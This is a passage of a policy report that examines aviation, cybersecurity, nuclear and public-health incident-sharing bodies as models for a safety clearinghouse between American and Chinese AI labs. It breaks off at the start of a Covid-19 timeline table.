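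But if a Chinese lab loses control of its own model on its own servers, every role belongs to China, and no other country would have a right to send anyone. Most of the near misses that a clearinghouse would collect are like this, comparable to a Chinese-built plane with a Chinese crew landing safely at a Chinese airport after a close call.

American and Chinese AI labs also share less of a supply chain than the two countries' aviation industries do. China flies American aircraft, so both countries needed to know whether the 737 was safe. The nearest equivalents in AI are Chinese open models that American companies run, widely used software, and outside testers who work for several labs. Reports about these would probably be the easiest to exchange. Knowing why a training run failed might also help a rival build a stronger model, whereas the cause of a plane crash rarely helps a rival build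 a faster plane.

The lack of a similar treaty for AI may matter less than it seems. ICAO cannot fine a country that stays silent, and Fliegerfaust cites an airline industry figure that only 63% of reports on accidents investigated between 2019 and 2023 were completed in line with countries' obligations. But the aviation treaty gave American investigators the right to join the work on flight 5735 before anyone knew what the recorders contained, so they did not have to negotiate for access during a crisis. Labs could create a similar right by contract, agreeing in advance what evidence the clearinghouse's staff may see after a serious incident.

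They could also copy two smaller rules. If a lab must approve the final text of its report, 30 days without a reply could count as approval, so that a cautious legal department couldn't block the report by never answering. And if a lab disagrees with the staff's account of what went wrong, the staff could append the lab's objection, with identifying details removed.

NASA's system is closer to what a clearinghouse would do, but it succeeds partly because it receives so many reports. If a dozen labs each sent one report a month, the clearinghouse would receive 144 a year, which NASA receives in about half a day. A dozen labs are also too few to keep the sender anonymous. Individual engineers could report for themselves, as pilots do, which would raise the number of potential senders from a dozen to thousands. However, each report would still point to the engineer's employer, which might regard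 it as a leak of trade secrets.

Immunity is the hardest part to copy across a border. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it is the agency that would otherwise punish them. A clearinghouse in a third country cannot waive an American or Chinese penalty, so each government would have to promise its own labs leniency.

China has had a confidential aviation reporting system similar to NASA's since the 2000s, and both belong to an international group of such systems whose aims include exchanging safety information. AI labs could follow this pattern instead of using a single clearinghouse. One body in each country would remove the names from reports and exchange only the cleaned versions with the other. Each lab would disclose its identity only to a body governed by its own country's law, and each government could attach a waiver to reports sent there. But every exchanged report would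 reveal its country of origin, which would narrow the possible senders from about twelve to six or seven. Labs in either country might also hesitate to report problems to a body that their own government could easily search.

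## What happened when American and Chinese cyber incident teams shared information?

American and Chinese cyber incident teams exchanged warnings as members of an international forum. The two national teams also dealt with each other directly, though without agreed procedures. Both governments then made sharing information harder. In 2019 American export rules led the forum to suspend the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, though it still has other Chinese members. Since 2021 Chinese law has required companies to report software flaws to their government, which has made foreigners reluctant to tell those companies about new flaws.

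### What response teams exchange

A computer emergency response team (CERT), also called a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), handles cyber incidents for a country or an organization. A national team coordinates the response to serious attacks, sends out early warnings and is the official point of contact for foreign teams, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

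Suppose someone hijacks a server in Shanghai and uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio. The American team sends its Chinese counterpart the server's address, the times of the attacks and a sample of the traffic. The Chinese team finds the company that runs the server and asks it to disconnect the machine. Neither team has to identify the hijacker, which helps keep politics out of the exchange. If the evidence pointed to a Chinese government agency, the Chinese team would probably have little freedom to help.

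Teams also exchange signs of infection, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and details of vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit. Vulnerability details are the most sensitive because an attacker who learns of an unrepaired flaw can use it.

### The forum that links them

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) is an association of cyber incident teams. According to its own history, the United States had several such teams by 1989, and differences in language, time zone and working standards made it hard for teams to deal with one another. In October of that year, a self-spreading program called the Wank worm showed how badly they needed to communicate, and they formed FIRST in 1990. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes the early responders as a tight-knit community who could not easily trust newcomers to their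 field.

At the end of 2025, FIRST had 824 teams across 116 countries (FIRST, 2026), up from 492 teams in 92 countries when it suspended Huawei. SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) lists Google and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, among the members.

China's national team, the National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC), is a full member too. It also has its own network of partners, which included 274 teams in 81 countries and regions in 2021. ransomware.live's *8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, a third-party directory updated in March 2026, lists six more Chinese teams as members of FIRST. They belong to Alibaba, China Mobile, Tencent Cloud, the telecoms company ZTE and the camera makers Dahua and Hikvision.

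FIRST mostly introduces teams to one another and does not strip senders' names from their reports, so it is not a clearinghouse in the sense used here. According to FIRST's *Annual Report 2019-2020* (2020), its first aim is for a team under attack to immediately have a contact at the network the attack comes from. FIRST also runs special interest groups, where members discuss threats and write standards, and an automated platform for sharing information about malicious software.

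One of its standards, the Traffic Light Protocol, would be easy for a clearinghouse to copy. The sender marks each message with a color that tells recipients how far they may pass it on:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
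| Clear | Anyone |

The labels depend on trust, because a sender can't see what happens to an amber message after it arrives. A label also can't stop a government with the legal power to demand the message from whoever received it.

### Direct contact and the 2015 hotline

Outside FIRST, the American and Chinese national teams had cooperated for a couple of years by 2015, but only case by case. The Diplomat's *Can the US and China Cooperate on the First (and Last) Line* (2015) reports that they had no joint protocol for handling requests and had not agreed what information one side had to supply before the other would act. In the hospital example, the Chinese team could have replied that the traffic sample was too short, or not replied at all, without breaking any agreement.

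China had cooperated more closely with Japan and South Korea. The three countries' teams met every year, shared threat data and kept a technical hotline open around the clock. They also reportedly had a procedure for escalating a crisis. China and Japan distrusted each other, so distrust between governments does not by itself rule out such an arrangement. However, The Diplomat gives no evidence of how well the hotline worked.

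A political dispute had already interrupted contact between the American and Chinese governments once. Their leaders promised to cooperate more closely on cybersecurity at a summit in June 2013, but the effort collapsed in May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi tried again. Each government promised not to conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not forbid ordinary espionage. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with malicious activity, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

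The ministers first met that December and agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should answer, which were part of what the technical teams had lacked. In the spring of 2016 officials held a tabletop exercise to talk through invented cases of cybercrime and network attacks, and they later agreed to hold another. The hotline opened that August. It connected the US Department of Homeland Security, which then housed the American national team, to China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, rather than to CNCERT/CC, the American team's natural counterpart.

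In October 2017, the Trump administration held a new dialogue with China on law enforcement and cybersecurity, at which both sides endorsed continued use of the hotline. The dialogue then lapsed. Neither government has published a record of the calls, so outsiders can't tell whether the hotline ever helped in a real incident or when officials stopped using it.

The promise about trade secrets also fared badly. Within weeks of the agreement, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state were still attacking American technology and drug companies. By December 2018, when American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers, American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement.

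The Diplomat recommended isolating the technical teams from politics, but the teams have since become more political. CISA regularly publishes warnings that attribute attacks to Chinese state hackers, and in December 2024 CNCERT/CC accused American intelligence of stealing trade secrets from Chinese technology companies. Both teams may well be right, but a team that publicly accuses a foreign government will find it harder to ask that government's engineers for help.

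### Huawei's suspension

Huawei says its product security team joined FIRST in 2010. The team receives reports of flaws in Huawei's equipment and coordinates the repairs. Many other FIRST members ran networks that contained this equipment, so they had a practical reason to want the team there.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed organizations with controlled goods or technology without a license. The department changed its export rules again in August, and FIRST took legal advice. TF-CSIRT, a European association that keeps a directory of response teams, dates the end of Huawei's membership to September 2, 2019.

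FIRST said it had to suspend Huawei to comply with the export rules and regretted the result, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. It made no complaint about Huawei's conduct, and its executive director, Chris Gibson, said the forum ought to include companies such as Huawei. Udemans, a reporter for the technology news site TechNode, quotes FIRST's warning that when regulation directly affects cooperation, "the stability and security of the internet can be placed at risk." Huawei did not respond to FierceTelecom's request for comment.

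FIRST had little choice. It is a nonprofit incorporated in North Carolina, so it is bound by American law, and many of the members who would have been sharing technical details with Huawei were American companies. Its legal advice is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether the rules required a suspension or the lawyers were being cautious.

Another American body, the engineers' association IEEE, reached a different conclusion that year. It had stopped Huawei employees from reviewing and editing research papers because of the Entity List, and the China Computer Federation threatened to suspend all dealings with it. The IEEE then asked the US government what the rules meant and lifted the restriction, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*. The IEEE's case was easier, however, because academic papers are meant for publication, while much of what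 FIRST's members exchange is not.

The suspension shut Huawei out of the special interest groups and the platform for sharing information about malicious software. The Wall Street Journal reported that this could slow Huawei's repair of flaws in its systems. Slower repairs would have hurt its customers around the world, including rural American phone companies that still had temporary permission from the Commerce Department to deal with Huawei. No public evidence shows that the suspension delayed any particular repair.

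FIRST's annual report refers to suspending "teams in good standing", so Huawei was apparently not the only team suspended. FIRST kept ties with China. Gibson gave a keynote speech at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing the same year, and a board member, Serge Droz, spoke at China's World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The annual report has a photograph from the Beijing conference on its cover.

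FIRST had said it would work with Huawei and the Commerce Department to resolve the problem. In June 2020 the department eased the rules for one kind of cooperation by letting companies release certain technology to Huawei without a license while developing international standards. *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that technology and telecoms companies had asked for the change. The change may have helped with FIRST's work on standards, but warning others about live attacks is a different activity.

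Huawei does not seem to have returned to FIRST. In November 2025 TF-CSIRT still listed it as a non-member of FIRST, and ransomware.live takes its entry for Huawei from TF-CSIRT rather than from FIRST. TF-CSIRT considered Huawei's team for accreditation in 2020 and again in 2023 and 2024, but did not accept it either time. Huawei did become a full member elsewhere in January 2021, under the directory's joint entry for the African and Islamic countries' associations of response teams.

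The United States put Dahua and Hikvision on the Entity List in October 2019, yet ransomware.live's directory lists both as members of FIRST in 2026. If the directory is right, being on the Entity List no longer excludes every company from FIRST. FIRST may have found a lawful way to include them, or the rules may treat them differently from Huawei, which faces some restrictions specific to it.

### Kaspersky's suspension

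FIRST used the same measure against a Russian team in 2022. The team belongs to Kaspersky, a Moscow security company, and responds to incidents in industrial systems such as power plants and factories. When it joined in 2020, Droz, by then FIRST's chair, said he was particularly delighted because Kaspersky had been among the first to support the forum's code of ethics, SecurityBrief Asia reported.

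The team announced on March 28, 2022, that FIRST had temporarily suspended its membership. Russia had invaded Ukraine a month earlier, and Western governments had responded with sweeping sanctions. Sanctions law and wartime distrust of Russian companies are therefore both likely reasons, but Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) does not give FIRST's explanation. In the statement, the team objected that the decision undermines the trust the profession depends on, and said the profession had been built on impartial cooperation between experts from different countries for decades. It is unclear whether FIRST has readmitted the team.

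The objection has some merit, since an industrial operator that uses Kaspersky's products gains nothing when the company learns about threats later than its competitors do. But other members might reasonably have feared that Russian authorities could compel the company to pass on what it heard, even if its engineers didn't want to. The problem goes beyond these two companies. At a UN internet forum in 2023, response teams from several regions named sanctions and political polarization among their main difficulties, according to Digital Watch's *CSIRTs* (2023).

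### China's 48-hour rule

Chinese law restricts sharing from China's side. The Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect in September 2021, give companies 48 hours to report a newly discovered flaw in hardware or software they supply to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The regulations only encourage others to report, though Flashpoint, an American security company, describes the duty as covering any person or organization in China.

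A second provision matters more for a clearinghouse. It bars anyone from giving unpublished details of a flaw to "overseas organizations or individuals" other than the product's maker, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Most Dangerous Precedent*. A clearinghouse in Singapore or Geneva would be such an organization. A Chinese lab that found a flaw in a widely used program could warn the company or volunteers who maintain it, but apparently could not tell the clearinghouse until the flaw was public.

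The rule requires MIIT to share the reports with CNCERT/CC and the Ministry of Public Security, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. CNCERT/CC's vulnerability database has partners with access to these reports. These partners include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and Topsec, a Chinese military contractor that the think tank connects to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

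The Chinese team that foreign responders contact for help also passes reports of flaws to partner organizations that hack foreigners. The legal duty to share the reports and the partners' access to them are documented, but it is much harder to establish what the partners do with them. The Record summarizes the Atlantic Council's work as showing that state hackers go on to exploit the reported flaws, but the Atlantic Council found only that the arrangement allows the reports to reach organizations with offensive missions. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that a rise in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new rule. That is an informed inference from timing, since Microsoft did not trace particular attacks to particular reports.

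This kind of suspicion predates the rule. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, compared when the American national vulnerability database and a Chinese one published the same flaws. The Chinese database was first 43% of the time overall, but only 3% of the time for flaws exploited by malware linked to Chinese hacking groups. It also took longer to publish severe flaws than mild ones. One explanation is that officials held back the flaws their hackers were using. Another is that dangerous flaws went through a slower review for innocent reasons, but that would not easily explain the drop from 43% to 3%.

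### The penalty for reporting Log4j

The most famous test of the new rule came within three months. Log4j is a free tool that records events in Java software, and a vast number of programs contain it. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Alibaba Cloud did what responders everywhere would have advised and told the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain the tool and began working on a repair.

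In December, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The suspension is well documented, but it is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rule or on a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract. In a separate paper, the Atlantic Council cites a source who said the contract was the more likely basis, but it considers the rule equally applicable.

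Either way, the penalty was for telling the ministry late, not for telling foreigners, since the rule allows a finder to tell a product's maker. Other Chinese companies could easily conclude that they should tell the government first, or at least at the same time. A Chinese AI lab would probably conclude the same about reporting to a clearinghouse, in which case the clearinghouse should assume that Beijing already has any vulnerability report the lab sends it.

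The case also shows that the rule did not immediately end Chinese reporting, because it was already in force when Alibaba Cloud told Apache about one of the worst flaws in years. The Institute for Security and Technology had predicted that the rule would shut off an important source of the world's knowledge about vulnerabilities.

### Microsoft's limits on Chinese companies

The rule affects the information foreigners send to China as well as the information that leaves it. Microsoft has run the Microsoft Active Protections Program, an early-warning program for security companies, since 2008. Members get details of flaws in Microsoft's products up to two weeks before the public fix, so that their products can block attacks from the day a flaw becomes public. Members have included about a dozen Chinese companies.

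A Chinese member had abused this access at least once. In 2012 Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPTech Technologies for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after attack code that Microsoft had given to members turned up in China.

In July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China and linked two of them to the state. Starting in late June, it had sent details of the flaws to members of the program, and attacks began on July 7, the day before it released the first fix. The timing made many researchers suspect a leak from the program. But a researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, so the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere or found them independently. Microsoft has not publicly identified any member as the source of a leak.

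Microsoft changed the program anyway. It said in August 2025 that companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to their governments, including China, would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how an attack works. They would instead get a general written description when the fix was released publicly. So customers of the Chinese companies lost their head start, even if their supplier had never leaked anything.

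Chinese engineers have noticed the wider decline in sharing. In a January 2026 post on FIRST's site, the author recalls hearing on a trip to China that "People no longer share vulnerabilities with us." Colleagues at home replied that Chinese state hackers would only use the information to attack them. A July 2025 post on the same site describes a time when its author "could freely exchange information with peers worldwide."

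### Planning for the day the law changes

Routine technical sharing survived much hostility between the two governments, including indictments and accusations of espionage. It suffered most when a law applied directly to the members. Huawei lost access to FIRST, and Chinese companies lost their early warnings from Microsoft, because of where they were based and what a government could require. Huawei had not broken FIRST's rules, and most of the companies Microsoft cut off had not leaked anything.

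Basing a clearinghouse outside the United States would solve only part of this. Unlike FIRST, a Swiss or Singaporean body would not be an American organization, but its American members would still have to obey export controls and its Chinese members would still have to report vulnerabilities to their ministry. The founders should therefore expect to lose a member at short notice one day, and the contract should set out what happens then. It could require the staff to keep protecting a suspended lab's earlier reports and to destroy any record of its identity on the usual schedule. Without such protections, a lab might hesitate to report anything while the two governments were quarreling.

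If a clearinghouse openly published the lessons that are safest to share, such as a warning to check test environments for live internet access, suspended labs could still use them. Huawei's engineers could likewise still read FIRST's published standards, which are open to anyone.

Microsoft kept the Chinese companies in the program but gave them less detail and shared it later. A clearinghouse between rival labs could handle dangerous information in a similar way, with the same rules for every member, whatever its nationality. It could send a working jailbreak only to the lab that makes the model, then give the other labs a general description after the flaw is fixed. Most training mistakes leave nothing for an outsider to attack, so the clearinghouse could share reports of them with every member immediately.

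## How do nuclear plant operators in rival countries share incident reports?

Nuclear plant operators in rival countries share incident reports through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a private body that circulates the reports among its members and keeps them from the public. American, Chinese and Russian operators all belong, and the Russian operators have stayed in since their country invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments have two separate systems, a treaty for emergencies and a slower exchange of lessons among regulators. WANO is a close model for a clearinghouse between rival AI labs, but its members rarely compete for the same customers, and there is little public evidence of how much safer it has made them.

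### From Chernobyl to Moscow

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a test, and the reactor exploded. The control rods in that type of reactor could briefly raise the power as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen this at another plant in 1983, but nobody had fixed it, and the operators apparently did not know how dangerous it was. The Soviet government announced the accident nearly three days later, after a Swedish plant had detected the fallout.

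The accident also hurt companies that ran different kinds of reactors. Italy, for example, closed its nuclear plants after Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987. Operators from East and West concluded that an accident at one plant affected them all, and they founded WANO in Moscow on May 15, 1989, according to WANO. They had a model in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* says that WANO based many of its programs on INPO's.

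WANO now has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors. It has a head office in London, a support office in Shanghai and four regional centres. Chinese companies belong to all four:

| Regional centre | Other members include | Chinese members include |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | American and Canadian utilities | China Huaneng Group, State Power Investment Corporation |
| Paris | Operators in France, Britain, Spain and Ukraine | China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) |
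| Tokyo | Operators in Japan, South Korea, India and Pakistan | China National Nuclear Corporation |
| Moscow | Operators in Russia, Armenia and Belarus | Jiangsu Nuclear Power Corporation |

The first two rows are based on WANO's *Atlanta Centre* and *Paris Centre*, and the last two on a July 2022 list in WANO (2024). Members join a centre for its location or particular expertise. China has bought reactor designs from the United States, France and Russia, which probably explains why its companies are spread across so many centres.

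Five of the Atlanta centre's 36 members are Chinese, which is some evidence that American and Chinese AI labs could belong to one organization. But Chinese engineers may not see much of American plants through their membership. The centre has only 11 staff, compared with 157 in Paris, and its director is also a vice president of INPO, which evaluates American plants itself.

CGN's membership is more surprising, because the United States put the company on the Entity List in August 2019, a few weeks before the cybersecurity forum FIRST suspended Huawei over the same list. CGN is still a WANO member, perhaps partly because WANO is based in London rather than the United States and CGN belongs to its Paris centre.

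### What happens to a report

Suppose a maintenance crew in China follows a faulty procedure, closes the wrong valve and nearly ruins a cooling pump. If the event meets WANO's criteria, the plant must report it. Analysts compare it with reports from other plants and decide whether it deserves wider attention. They may write a Significant Event Report, which analyzes the event so other plants can learn from it. For the most important events and trends, they write a Significant Operating Experience Report, with recommendations that members are expected to carry out. According to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, review teams later check whether each plant's response worked. The reports go into a members-only archive.

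The review teams consist mainly of people who work at other members' plants. In July 2026, for example, 13 people from the Moscow centre spent two weeks at Russia's floating nuclear plant. They watched it operate, read technical documents and examined areas such as maintenance and radiation protection, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant 'rank it on par with Russia's* (2026). The team's report goes to the member's senior managers.

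WANO reviews each plant every four years and follows up two years later. It now also collects quarterly data from every unit on about 60 indicators, such as whether the maintenance backlog is growing, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*.

These checks help reveal what members withhold, which an AI clearinghouse would also struggle to find out. Some plants report nothing even though they have a duty to report. WANO's chief executive told the EPRI Journal (2017) that the organization still occasionally saw "silent" units, which reported no events for a whole year, and that it worked with them to improve. A reviewer who spends two weeks at such a plant can ask the maintenance crew what went wrong that year, which a clearinghouse that only read submitted reports could not do.

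### What governments tell each other

Chernobyl also led governments to adopt the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986. It covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, and that could endanger people in another country. A country that has such an accident must "forthwith" tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then pass on what those countries need to protect themselves, such as the size of the release and the weather. The United States, China and Russia are all parties.

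The treaty still relies on governments to admit that an accident has happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no country ever reported one. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the treaty may not have required a notification.

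The other official system is the incident reporting system of the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. It is slower and is used to share lessons from incidents. A country's nuclear regulator usually writes the reports. They describe what failed, why, and what the plant did about it, so they often arrive months after the event. Regulators sent about 80 a year in the 2010s. The public cannot read them, because the organizers want regulators to be frank. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Working Group on Operating Experience (WGOE)*, a group of experts met periodically to look for trends in the reports and oversaw their quality.

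| | WANO | Early notification convention | Incident reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Plant operators | Governments | Mostly regulators |
| What they report | Events that meet set criteria, including near misses | Accidents that may spread radiation abroad | Events with lessons for other plants |
| Speed | Prompt notice of serious events, analysis later | At once | Often months |
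| Who sees it | Members | Countries at risk and the IAEA | Regulators and other approved users |

The nuclear industry therefore reports emergencies through one channel and shares lessons through another, much as the AI field would if it had both a government incident channel and a clearinghouse. It also handles security separately. IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* leaves out experience with nuclear security, mainly because some of that information may have to stay confidential. This supports starting an AI clearinghouse with accidents.

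### Does it work, and for whom?

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer worldwide in the decade after WANO began. Sharing reports may have helped, but regulators also became stricter in those years, and operators had commercial reasons to keep reactors running. WANO has completed more than 1,000 peer reviews, but outsiders can't compare the results with later accidents because the reviews are confidential.

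Secrecy may also protect bad operators. People who live near a plant cannot find out that reviewers were alarmed by it, and their government may not either. WANO said in a 2023 presentation that it has no formal relationship with regulators at the global level, though its regional centres may talk to them. Operators, however, can publicize good results. After the review of its floating plant, the Russian state company Rosatom announced that the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it against the report.

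The hardest test came in Japan, where Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a WANO member, owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters there. The ground around the reactors that later melted down was only about 10 meters above the sea. Managers asked for more research and left the defenses unchanged. On March 11, 2011, a wave of about 14 meters flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

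TEPCO gave its estimate to the Japanese regulator only four days before the wave, so a body with legal powers missed the danger too, and WANO's secrecy alone does not explain the failure. WANO's reviews at that time looked at how people ran a plant rather than at whether its design could withstand a flood. Still, TEPCO belonged to a body devoted to learning from others and had not acted, even though the flooding of a French plant in 1999 had already shown engineers around the world what water could do to a reactor's safety systems.

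WANO responded by asking 14 senior executives from 12 countries to recommend changes, and it turned their recommendations into 12 projects. Reviews became more frequent. Review teams began to examine how plants manage the design features that keep reactors safe, and chief executives began to receive early notice of serious events, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). WANO also reviews company headquarters, where TEPCO's managers had put off a decision about the tsunami. But it still does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend design changes, so even a modern review might not have led to a higher sea wall.

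WANO kept confidentiality in place. The argument for it is that an engineer will show a visitor the worst part of a plant only if the visitor will keep quiet about it. WANO publishes some documents, such as its 2021 highlights report, which covers meetings, membership and programs but doesn't identify the plants that are doing badly.

A clearinghouse for AI labs could disclose a little more without naming anyone: how many reports it received, how many members sent none, and what share of its recommendations members had carried out. With only a dozen labs, it would have to be careful even with these figures, since readers might guess which lab had sent no reports.

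### Russia since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put WANO under more strain than any AI clearinghouse is likely to face in its first years. Russian troops occupied two plants, Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia, whose operators were WANO members affiliated with its Moscow centre at the time.

Ukraine's main operator, Energoatom, arranged in 2019 for the Paris centre to do its reviews from 2022. On March 31, 2022, about five weeks into the war, WANO's board transferred the whole company to the Paris centre, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022). The Chernobyl plant followed in July. In *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022), the plant complained that the Moscow centre had never condemned Russia's conduct, but said it would remain in WANO and continue exchanging experience.

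WANO could do little for Zaporizhzhia itself. In October 2022 its board resolved that no member's plant should become isolated from the industry. WANO's chief executive said it would normally have sent a review team to Zaporizhzhia immediately but could not until the team would be safe, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*.

Operators from the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia have also left the Moscow centre. They were on its member list in July 2022 and are now on the Paris list. The war is the obvious explanation, though the lists don't include reasons.

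The Russians have stayed in WANO. WANO's *Governance and structure* lists the head of Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's plants, on the same governing board as the head of America's INPO and executives from two Chinese companies. The chairman of WANO's Moscow centre, an Armenian, attended board meetings in Budapest in October 2025. Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the centre brought together staff from plants in Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus to discuss repair documents.

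Official bodies were less willing to keep working with Russia. The Nuclear Energy Agency suspended Russia in 2022, and WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, stopped inviting the Russian and Belarusian regulators that spring. FIRST suspended Kaspersky's team within weeks of the invasion. Western governments held back from broad sanctions on Rosatom, partly because their own plants depended on its fuel, and this may have made WANO's choice easier. If the law had forbidden dealings with Russian operators, WANO would probably have had to suspend them too.

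Staying together left the Moscow centre with fewer members outside Russia's circle, and so with fewer people who can review a Russian plant without any tie to Moscow. Reviewers from other centres could make up for this. The Paris and Moscow centres had already jointly conducted a review in Ukraine in 2017.

### How far AI labs could follow

A power company in Ohio does not lose customers to one in Shandong, so it can explain how it fixed a pump without helping a competitor. AI labs, by contrast, sell similar products to the same businesses around the world, so a tip that makes one lab's training runs more reliable may help it win customers from another. Nuclear companies do compete to export reactors, and Rosatom hopes to sell floating plants abroad, but WANO deals mainly with running reactors rather than designing them. An AI clearinghouse could similarly start with test environments, monitoring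 and the supervision of agents, and leave most training methods for later.

Nuclear operators also have stronger reasons to care about a foreign rival's accidents than AI labs do. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany ordered eight of its own reactors shut, which hurt the German companies that ran them. A disaster at one AI lab could likewise bring restrictions on all of them. But a smaller failure might send that lab's customers to its competitors, who would then have less reason to help prevent the next one.

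Peer review would be harder to copy than event reports. Engineers from a competing lab could learn a great deal in two weeks, so the reviewers would have to be the clearinghouse's own staff or outside testers bound by contract. AI systems also change too fast for a visit every four years. Sending 13 people to each of a dozen labs for two weeks a year would take 312 person-weeks on site, or about seven people working full time for a year. Companies of this size could afford that, but it would be harder to find reviewers whom both American and Chinese labs would let in.

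WANO's regional centres may be the most useful part for a clearinghouse to borrow. It could have one office mainly for American labs and another mainly for Chinese ones, both under a board with members from each country. A lab that fell out with its office could then move to the other, as Energoatom did, without leaving the organization. The founders could require every review team to include people from both offices, to keep the two from diverging as WANO's Moscow and Paris centres have.

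## Does outbreak reporting through the World Health Organization work between rivals?

Outbreak reporting through the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, works fairly well between rivals for first warnings but badly for detailed data. WHO learned of Covid-19 on the day of the first Chinese news report and alerted every government five days later, but it had no power to make China release the virus's genome or full case data. The United States, which accused WHO of helping China hide the outbreak, left the organization in January 2026. Countries and scientists have shared viruses more readily when they kept some control over them or got something in return.

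### The rules that followed SARS

In November 2002, people in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong began to fall ill with a new kind of pneumonia, which WHO later named SARS and which would kill 774 people in all. The international rules of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report it. WHO's Beijing office heard of the outbreak in an email on February 10, 2003, and the Chinese health ministry confirmed 305 cases the next day. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The Chinese government admitted the extent of the outbreak in Beijing only in April, after a military surgeon told journalists that hospitals were hiding patients.

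WHO's members then rewrote the International Health Regulations. The 2005 version covers any event that could become an international health emergency, whatever the disease, and almost every country accepted it. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the latest amendments, which took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025.

| Article | Main rule | What the latest amendments changed |
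|---|---|---|
| 6 | A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency | Little |
| 8 | If it has too little information to decide, it should keep WHO informed and consult it | "Should" replaced "may" |
| 9 | WHO may use unofficial reports, but must ask the government to verify them before acting | Nothing |
| 10 | The government must answer a request for verification within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO should tell other countries what it knows when the risk is great enough | "Should" replaced "may" in the second rule |
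| 11 | WHO keeps governments' reports from other countries until, for example, it declares an emergency or confirms that the disease has spread abroad | Little |

A government must notify WHO if an event meets two of four conditions: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 to report it, so they can lawfully take three days to notify WHO after learning of it.

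Article 9 addresses the main failure of 2003, when WHO had to wait for China to report. By January 2021, a growing majority of alerts reached WHO through news or social media, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *Second report on progress* (2021). WHO set up the panel at its members' request to review the response to Covid-19.

A clearinghouse would depend on an AI lab's employees, customers and outside testers for unofficial reports about the lab, and it should protect them better than WHO protects its informants. Article 9 requires WHO to tell the government concerned what it has heard, and lets it keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". An engineer is unlikely to report to a clearinghouse if her employer will normally learn her name.

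### January 2020, day by day

This timeline combines the Independent Panel's main report, *COVID-19* (2021), with an Associated Press investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020).

| Date | What WHO learned or did | What happened in China |
|---|---|---|
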